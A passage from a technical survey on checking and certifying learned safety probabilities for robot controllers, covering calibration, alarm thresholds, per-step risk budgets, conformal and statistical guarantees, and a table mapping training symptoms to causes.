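*F* is the prediction, *Y* is the outcome (0 or 1) and η is the success rate among all cases with the same prediction. The first part measures calibration. The second is small when the predictions separate likely successes from likely failures. Suppose half of the test states are steady and half are wobbling. A network that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. The correct probabilities score only slightly better, at 0.222, because most of the score comes from randomness that no network can predict.

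Francis-Meretzki and colleagues prove that the value function gives the lowest possible Brier score, and tested this on models that control robot arms from images and instructions. On real-arm tasks absent from training, one network scored 0.215 when trained on bootstrapped targets, compared with 0.288 when trained on final outcomes. A better Brier score does not guarantee better ranking, however. In a simulated test with another model, the score improved from 0.255 to 0.218, but the chance of ranking a failed run as riskier than a successful one fell from 69% to 65%.

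*EigenSafe* (2025) notes that common safety critics learn scores that are not calibrated to the true safety probability, which can make policies overly cautious. If a network still ranks states well, its calibration is easy to fix. Platt scaling fits a scale and an offset that are applied to the network's output before the final sigmoid. Isotonic regression maps old outputs to new ones with a fitted curve of any shape that never decreases. Neither method can distinguish two states that have the same original output.

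Checking a learned safety probability usually requires final outcomes. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) instead fits a calibration curve from single transitions. Among states with the same prediction, the average Bellman target must equal that prediction. For perpetual safety, predicting zero in every state also passes this test. The paper's error bound assumes discounting and grows as 1/(1 − γ), so it gives no guarantee at γ = 1.

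### Missed failures, false alarms and the threshold

A monitor can miss a state that is too dangerous, or raise an alarm in one that is safe enough. Mean squared error doesn't distinguish between these mistakes. Suppose success is certain from 99% of states and has a probability of 0.5 from the other 1%. A network that outputs 1 everywhere misses every dangerous state. A second network outputs 0.95 and 0.45, which is 0.05 too low everywhere, but with an alarm threshold of 0.9 it classifies every state correctly. Both networks have a mean squared error of 0.0025. A designer should therefore report the two error rates separately, and test on enough dangerous states to measure how often the monitor misses them.

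If the probabilities are calibrated, we can calculate the threshold from how bad a fall is compared with a stop. Suppose stopping the robot always prevents a fall, and a fall is 200 times as bad as a stop. Stopping is then worthwhile when the chance of a fall exceeds 1 in 200, so the threshold for the safety probability is 0.995.

If the learned probabilities aren't calibrated, the designer has to tune the threshold on test runs. *SEVI* (2026), a method for training real robots safely, used 50 successful and 50 failed runs per task. The resulting thresholds on predicted risk ranged from 0.44 to 0.65, and moving them by 20% changed success rates by less than 9%. With only 50 failures, though, a threshold that catches all of them in a fresh test could still miss up to 6% of failures, by the 3/*n* rule. The designer also can't use equal numbers of successes and failures to estimate how often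 an alarm is right in normal use, where failures are rarer.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues set their alarm threshold using only successful runs. This limits how often a successful run triggers an alarm, but not how often the alarm misses a failure.

Small risks add up, so a monitor that checks every step also needs a limit on the risk of the whole run, ε. Goodall and Belardinelli give each step its own risk limit and require these limits to add up to at most ε. For a total risk of 1% over 500 steps, equal limits are 0.002% per step, which corresponds to a safety probability threshold of 0.99998. Goodall and Belardinelli consider equal limits too cautious, and also suggest subtracting only the immediate risk of each action from the total risk still allowed.

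They state that the total risk is then at most ε if the backup policy's initial risk is also below ε. This bound seems too low by up to a factor of two, because the backup may act first and incur its own risk, after which the monitor can still accept actions with risks of up to ε in total. A safe limit is the backup's initial risk plus the sum of the allowances.

### When the monitor changes the states

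An estimate can pass all these tests and still be wrong in use, because a monitor changes which states the robot visits. Tabbara and colleagues made their filters more cautious by switching to the safe policy earlier, but violations didn't fall steadily, and the filter with the largest safety correction had 11. They suggest that 50 drives per setting were too few to show a clear trend, and that the safe policy now took over in states that were rare in its training.

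The designer must also test the policy whose risk the critic estimates. Goodall and Belardinelli's critic estimates the risk of the backup policy, while the critic in Recovery RL estimates the risk of the task and recovery policies together. To check an estimate of a backup's risk, the designer should run the task policy with the monitor on, record the states where the backup takes over, and start reference rollouts of the backup from those states. In PVF's monitoring test, such rollouts could have shown how much of the shortfall came from unfamiliar states and how much from accumulated risk.

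Disagreement between critics can serve as a warning on real hardware, where a program can't restart from a chosen state. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) analyses a simulated pole-balancing failure in which the critics disagreed strongly before the mistake. The safety policy was already in control, so the switch to it had come too late.

In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) predict from camera images whether a car will stay on the track, and adapt the predictor to new conditions without new labels. This substantially reduced false positives. But the adaptation works by making the predictor's outputs more decisive, so a designer should retest calibration afterwards.

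### Statistical guarantees

Many recent guarantees for learned safety values use conformal prediction, which uses past errors to bound the error in new predictions. Tabbara and colleagues applied it to a network's estimates of a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest car. They measured how much the network overestimated the margin in 10,000 states and chose a value *q* that about 94% of the errors didn't exceed. Subtracting *q* from a new estimate gives a lower bound that holds with probability at least 94%.

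This method fails when applied directly to a safety probability because it bounds the outcome of one run rather than its probability. Suppose the estimate for a steady delivery robot is exactly 2/3. A third of runs still end in a fall, with an outcome of 0, so *q* is 2/3 and the lower bound is 0. The method can work if the program compares each estimate with the success rate of many rollouts. Mao and colleagues instead use it to bound the calibration error.

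The guarantee is also an average over states. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) notes that the guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that new states must come from the same mix as the old ones. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a correction that limits the share of unsafe states within a learned safe set, and *From Global to Local* (2026) proves a similar limit for a learned reach-avoid policy. Even if that share is only 1%, the unsafe states could all be in a doorway that the robot uses every day.

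A bound that holds at each step does not necessarily hold over a whole run with the same confidence, as *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) points out. Dividing the permitted error among the steps fixes this but requires many calibration runs. For 95% confidence over 200 steps, each step needs 99.975% confidence, which takes at least 3,999 calibration runs.

Testing the finished system is simpler. Tabbara and colleagues run the car with its filter *N* times, count *k* failures and describe the safety probability by a Beta(*N* − *k*, *k* + 1) distribution. The 5th percentile of this distribution is the standard exact lower 95% confidence bound for a success rate, and with *k* = 0 it gives the 3/*n* rule. Two failures in 50 runs would give a safety probability of at least 0.88 with 95% confidence. The test covers the filter, the policies and their interaction,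 but only for starting states like those tested.

Guarantees that hold during learning need far more data. Goodall and Belardinelli prove one for a program that estimates transition probabilities. The required number of visits to each state-action pair grows as

$$\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\right)^2 |S|\,\log\frac{|A|\,|S|}{\delta}$$

where *H* is the horizon, ε′ the permitted error, |*S*| and |*A*| the numbers of states and actions, and δ the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. For the delivery robot's four states and one action, with *H* = 100, ε′ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1.8 billion, before a constant factor. Checking one finished policy from one state to the same accuracy takes about 18,000 runs, even with the cautious Hoeffding formula.

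Certification data must also be separate from the data used to choose what to certify. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) computes sets of states from which a system can stay safe for *N* steps with a stated confidence. The proof requires independent data for each step of the calculation and a set fixed in advance. If the program reuses the data to search for the set, the guarantee no longer applies. The same problem arises when a designer picks the best of five seeds and reports its score from the runs used to pick it.

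### From symptom to cause

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| All values near 0 | no success signal, or one that hasn't spread; the true probability may also be 0 | check the value at the target, then run rollouts from a few states |
| All values near 1 | a high starting value that waiting preserves, unfinished runs counted as successes, or too few failures in the data | retrain from 0, and count the failures and unfinished runs |
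| Values growing without limit | bootstrapping with a network on data from another policy | train on final outcomes, or on data from the policy itself |
| Seeds disagreeing | too little data, unstable training or several solutions | add data, and run rollouts where the seeds differ most |
| Good ranking, poor calibration | a discount, or too many failures in the training batches | compare outputs with success rates in fresh runs, then recalibrate |
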